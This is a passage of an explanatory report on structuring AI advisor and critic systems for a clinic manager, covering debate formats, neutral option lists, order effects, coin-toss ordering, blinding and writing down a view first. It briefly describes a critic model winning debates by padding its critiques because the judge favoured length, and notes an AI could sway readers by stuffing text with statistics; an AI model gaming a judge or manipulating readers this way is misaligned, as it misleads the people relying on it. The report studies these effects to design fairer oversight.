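Giving both sides equal turns also doesn't correct for differences in skill. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues had five debaters of different strengths face each other, with one simultaneous turn each, and rated them by their wins and losses, as in chess. Stronger models tended to get higher ratings, though every debater did better when it argued for the correct answer. The researchers also let one model draft four arguments and submit the most persuasive, which raised its rating but didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy.

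The debate format can favour one model over another. In the 2025 debates by Carro and colleagues, GPT-4o was more persuasive in simultaneous debates and Gemini 2.0 Flash in sequential ones, while o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did about equally well in both. The overall ranking stayed much the same, but a company could still pick a format that looks neutral and gives one model an advantage.

Using the same model as advisor and critic isn't enough to balance the two sides. Kenton and colleagues did this in their 2026 experiments, and in early runs the critic still won on almost every problem. Its critiques had grown much longer, and the judge favoured length. The researchers restored the balance by limiting critiques and rebuttals, but not the solution, to between 50 and 150 words. They acknowledge that this limit sometimes keeps the critic from explaining a real flaw clearly.

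So unequal limits produced better results than equal freedom. The clinic could set its own limits the same way, by running the exchange on past purchases whose results it knows and adjusting them until the manager's decisions are as accurate as possible. The two systems shouldn't win equally often. If the advisor is right about three-quarters of the time, an ideal manager would side with the critic on about a quarter of the proposals, so a critic that wins half is winning too often.

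## Neutral option lists and hidden or random order

A neutral option list shows the manager every option with the evidence for and against it, and no system recommends one. A critic therefore has no recommendation to attack, and no system has the last word. A right of reply, by contrast, still leaves two systems arguing over one recommendation.

### Evidence without a recommendation

The best-known version of this idea is evaluative AI, which Miller (2023) proposed in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* Miller compares two hypothetical friends who help with hard decisions. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends the advice. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you evidence for and against that option and any alternatives you raise. Most AI advisors work like Bluster, but only three people out of more than 100 at one of Miller's talks preferred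 Bluster. This poll isn't evidence of which friend leads to better decisions.

Miller's worked example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that narrows seven possible diagnoses to three. The doctor picks one to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for the diagnosis, and its asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor can examine the other two in the same way, and makes the diagnosis alone. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, calls such tools "pre-conclusive" because they help people reason but leave the conclusion to them.

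Miller's paper is a position paper and reports no experiment. It recommends evaluative AI for medium- and high-stakes decisions that people have time to explore, so this approach might suit the clinic's choice of booking software but not dozens of routine purchase requests. Miller concedes that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing several options probably takes more mental effort than checking one.

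Miller cites a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists that complicates the case for a list. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every option didn't do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it. A list gives the manager that evidence, but a manager who reads it without testing any option may gain little, whereas an AI critic at least does the testing.

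### Does it work?

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. An AI model had also predicted each house's price, and the researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them.

The model's evidence came from a measure called the weight of evidence. For a feature $x$ of the house and a possible price $h$,

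$$\text{weight of evidence} = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}$$

If 60% of expensive houses are new and 20% of the others are, newness is 3-to-1 evidence for a high price. The model adds up the weights of all the features, so their order doesn't affect its prediction, though it can affect a person who reads them.

One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence about the predicted price. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction. The third group saw the evidence about all three prices without a prediction, which is close to a neutral list.

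| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed with the model when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 74% | 18% |
| Its evidence only | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence about every price | 53% | 24% |

Hiding the prediction reduced over-reliance. Adding the evidence about the other prices didn't reduce it further, but prevented most of the under-reliance that hiding the prediction had caused. People with the full list also had slightly better Brier scores, which reward confidence in right answers and penalise it in wrong ones. They scored 0.27, against 0.29 for people shown the prediction, where lower is better. All three groups took about 18 minutes, though Miller had expected extra effort.

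As with second opinions, whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how good the advisor is. If the model is right in a share $a$ of cases, replacing its prediction with the list changes accuracy by at most

$$20.6\,(1-a) - 6.6\,a$$

percentage points. This is an upper limit because someone who rejects the wrong price can still pick another wrong one. The list breaks even with a model that is right 76% of the time at best. With a model that is right 90% of the time it would cost about 4 points or more, if people reacted to a better model in the same way.

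A list also doesn't protect people from bad evidence. For one house, the evidence for a medium price was all favourable and the evidence for a high price was strongly unfavourable. In a smaller follow-up experiment, everyone who saw the list chose medium, although the right answer was high. A critic that challenged the evidence might have helped them.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, looked at whether people use evidence when they also have an AI's conclusion. The 208 participants each saw eight factual claims, each with an AI's verdict, its stated certainty and two documents they could open. Some participants also got an explanation of the verdict, others an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and others no real explanation. For each claim, all participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

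Participants used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, and the type of explanation made no detectable difference. They said they had based 68% of their decisions at least partly on the documents, compared with 52% for the explanation and 41% for the verdict. About two-thirds opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies, where the evidence was behind external links, only 10% to 28% of people clicked.

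Everyone in this experiment saw the AI's verdict, so it doesn't test a neutral list. The figures for what people relied on are also self-reported. But the experiment weakens Miller's worry that people won't look at evidence, at least when the evidence is one click away and they have up to five minutes per claim.

### The clinic's exchange as a list

The exchange about the booking software might look like this as a neutral list:

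| Option | Evidence for | Evidence against | Not yet known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the software now | Would save staff an estimated ten hours a week; other clinics are happy with the supplier; the price is fixed for three years | The switch takes two months; the price excludes technical support | Whether old patient records will transfer |
| Keep the current software | No two-month switch; the records stay where they are | Staff go on spending the ten hours a week | What the current software and its support will cost over three years |
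| Test the transfer on a sample of records, then decide | The clinic learns about the records before it signs | Any saving starts later | Whether the supplier would agree to a test and hold its price |

Rewriting the exchange changes its content as well as its tone. The critic's objection that records might not transfer becomes a question that somebody can answer. The second row shows a gap that was hidden before, because neither system had any reason to discuss the cost of the current software. The rewrite also adds a third option that appeared in neither text.

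The main weakness of this format is that someone has to choose the options. If the list left out that third option, every entry could be true and the manager would still miss what may be the best choice. Miller's skin tool has the same problem, because a doctor who trusts its shortlist may never consider the four diagnoses it left out. Whoever writes the list also decides what counts as evidence and how much space each point gets, so a biased author can steer the manager without recommending anything. This may be harder to notice than an open recommendation.

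One safeguard would be to let the advisor and the critic each add options and evidence to the list but not delete anything. The list would then get longer, and neither system could hide the other's points. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### A list has an order too

Doctors and researchers have long worked on neutral lists in the form of patient decision aids, which describe the treatments for a condition and their benefits and harms. Ubel, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *Testing whether decision aids introduce cognitive biases*, gave one to 663 women at high risk of breast cancer who could take tamoxifen, which lowers that risk. Women who read about the drug's risks first thought more favourably of it than women who read about its benefits first, a recency effect that occurred without an advisor or a critic.

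The order effect disappeared among women who were also told about other threats to their health. This remedy differs from showing competing treatments side by side, which the trial doesn't show to remove order effects. Perhaps the extra information gave the women something to compare the drug's risks with, so those risks seemed less alarming when they came last. For the clinic, the equivalent might be a line on how often the current software loses appointments or records.

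Other evidence on whether order matters in medical information is mixed. Heard, Rakow and Foulsham (2018), in *Understanding the effect of information presentation order and orientation on information search*, describe a 2002 experiment in which patients in a waiting room rated aspirin as a treatment, read about its benefits and risks, and rated it again. Their ratings fell by 10.9 points out of 100 when the risks came last and by 5.2 when the benefits came last. Heard and colleagues showed 152 students tables with three benefits and three risks of a treatment, asked for ratings only at the end, and found no consistent order effect.

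They suggest several reasons for the difference. Their two lists were equally long, whereas the aspirin text contained more about risks. Six short points are easy to remember together. And giving a first rating may have led the patients to judge step by step.

Eye tracking showed that the students mostly read all of one list before turning to the other, starting at the top or on the left, so a table doesn't make people take in both sides at once. They spent about half their time on each list when the benefits came first, but about 60% of it on the risks when the risks came first. They switched between the lists more often when the lists were side by side than when they were stacked, so a side-by-side layout probably brings people closer to actually comparing the two.

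Current guidance for decision aids treats balance as essential but is less strict about layout. *International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)* (Stacey, Volk and colleagues, 2025) summarises criteria agreed through votes by 202 people from 26 countries. A decision aid must list the options, including doing nothing where that is relevant. To limit harmful bias, it must also present good and bad features in a balanced way and state clearly who paid for it. Comparing options side by side is desirable but not required. The same applies to giving each probability in both wordings, such as "90% of records transfer" and "10% don't", which would make it harder for a critic to gain by rewording the advisor's figure. Volk, Lewis and colleagues (2026) published the full standards in *The BMJ* in June, as *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)*.

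Much of the evidence for side-by-side displays is about how balanced they seem to users. Abhyankar, Volk and colleagues (2013), in *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids*, found that 70% to 96% of users called a decision aid balanced when it had a side-by-side display, compared with 48% and 57% for two aids without one. But these ratings may not reveal an order effect, since the women in the tamoxifen trial might have called their text balanced in either order. Martin, Andersen and colleagues (2021), in *Providing Balanced Information about Options in Patient Decision Aids*, reviewed 64 articles, of which 42 measured balance and only eight examined features that might introduce bias. They advise developers to test new features for bias by experiment.

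It is also not settled whether people should see every option together. In *The benefits of discussing adjuvant therapies one at a time*, Zikmund-Fisher, Angott and Ubel (2011) tested a decision aid that had women consider hormonal therapy and chemotherapy separately, and reported benefits over the usual practice of presenting everything at once. A manager comparing eight suppliers might also do better with two or three decisions in a row than with one large table.

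### Tossing a coin for the order

If some order is unavoidable, a company can at least randomize it by having both systems write at the same time and tossing a coin to decide which text the manager reads first.

In the invented figures from the start, 64% of managers reject the proposal when the critic comes last and 46% when it comes first. If the critic always came last, managers would reject 640 of 1,000 requests. If a coin toss decided the order, they would reject about 320 of the 500 requests with the critic last and 230 of the 500 with the critic first, or 550 in all. With the coin toss, neither system gains an overall advantage from its position or is guaranteed to go last.

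But each manager still reads the texts in only one order, so at least 18 in 100 would have decided differently if the coin had landed the other way. A company that makes thousands of small purchases may not mind, because the errors in each direction roughly cancel out. A clinic that buys booking software once every ten years makes too few purchases for that to happen. Random order can also seem unfair to suppliers, since a coin toss may lead to different answers for two identical proposals.

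Random order also doesn't stop negative content from drawing more attention. If half of the students had seen the risks first and half the benefits, they would still have spent about 55% of their time on the risks.

A coin toss also lets the company measure the order effect, by comparing the requests in which the critic came last with the rest.

### Two readers in opposite orders

For an important decision, the clinic could ask two managers to read the same two texts in opposite orders and decide separately. If they disagree, the cause could be the order or a difference between the managers themselves.

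With the invented figures, the chance that they disagree is

$$0.64 \times 0.54 + 0.36 \times 0.46 = 0.511$$

The first term covers pairs in which only the manager who read the critic last rejects the proposal, and the second covers pairs in which only the other manager does. Without any order effect, both managers would reject it 55% of the time, and the chance of disagreement would be

$$2 \times 0.55 \times 0.45 = 0.495$$

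The managers disagree 51.1% of the time with a large order effect and 49.5% of the time without one. Most of their disagreements come from ordinary differences between people, so a single agreement or disagreement is almost no evidence about whether there is an order effect.

The gap is so small because an order effect of size $d$ adds only $d^2/2$ to the disagreement rate, or 1.6 percentage points when $d$ is 0.18. Even a company that knew the 49.5% figure in advance would need about 7,500 pairs of managers to detect the gap.

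Pooling the results works much better if the company also records which manager rejected the proposal. With the order effect, the manager who read the critic last rejects the proposal in about 68% of the disagreements (0.346/0.511). Without an order effect, that share would be 50%. About 120 pairs are enough to detect this difference, roughly the same number per order as in the earlier calculation for an 18-point effect.

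These figures are for a close decision that splits managers almost evenly. If the proposal is clearly good or clearly bad, most pairs will agree whatever the order. The check also doubles the reading time, and the clinic still has to settle the disagreements. It could have the two managers discuss their reasons before anyone decides, which might bring out a point one of them had overlooked.

### Hiding who wrote what

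Blinding means hiding information that might bias a judgement. In the clinic, the manager could read "Text A" and "Text B" without knowing which system advised, which criticised and which wrote first.

If the systems write simultaneously, neither writes first, so there is no order to hide. Hiding their roles is much harder, because readers can recognize criticism from its content. A manager who reads that the switch takes two months and that support costs extra will know that the critic wrote this, whatever the label. A third system could rewrite both texts in the same neutral tone, but readers would still recognize the objections, and the third system would then control the framing.

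Even if blinding worked, it would hide useful information about motive from the manager. Suppose an independent reviewer objects to 80% of bad proposals and 20% of good ones. An objection from this reviewer is 4-to-1 evidence that the proposal is bad, so a manager who started at 50% confidence that it was bad should move to 80%. An assigned critic objects to every proposal, so only the content of its objection is evidence. A manager who doesn't know the roles can't tell which case applies.

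In the fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues left out the names of the documents' sources so that participants' opinions of those sources wouldn't affect the results. Some participants said they found it hard to fully trust the evidence without the names. Others tried to work out the source from the format, the language and especially the use of statistics, and some treated a document as more credible because it contained numbers. Blinding may therefore replace a reasonable cue with a worse one, which could benefit an AI system that fills its text with figures.

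The standards for decision aids take the opposite approach to blinding and require disclosure of who paid. But the disclosure has to be specific, because knowing that the bank had an interest didn't help people choose between the two funds. The clinic's manager should probably know that the critic was instructed to argue against whatever the advisor recommended, and the coin toss can set the order.

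### Writing down a view before hearing any AI

A manager who writes down an opinion before reading either text can compare the AI systems' claims with it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this with one AI and no critic in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system gave the right assessment in two cases and the opposite of what the witnesses suggested in the third. Half of the participants gave their own judgement before seeing the AI's assessment, and half gave it after.

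In the case where the AI was wrong, 66% of those who judged first were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen its assessment. The people who had judged first then saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change their answer. Only 43% of them were right at this point, compared with 34% at the same step in the other group. This difference could be due to chance, since with groups of this size the true benefit could be nothing or as large as about 25 points. Many people moved away from the right answer even after writing it down.

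However, only 25 of the 150 participants ended up with the AI's wrong assessment when they had to confirm or change it, and 67 chose "medium". This looks more like a compromise between the AI and the witnesses than displacement, though it still produced wrong answers.

Judging first can also make people reject good advice. Le and colleagues mention studies in which radiologists used an AI's advice less when they had to reach their own opinion first, even though the AI was more accurate.

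If Heard and colleagues are right that an initial rating led the aspirin patients to judge step by step, writing down a view first could also strengthen recency and so help whichever of the two AI systems the manager reads last. The clinic could reduce this risk by not asking for another view until the manager has read both texts. The first written view would still be useful as a record. If a manager favoured the software beforehand and opposed it afterwards, a colleague can ask which of the critic's points changed the manager's mind.
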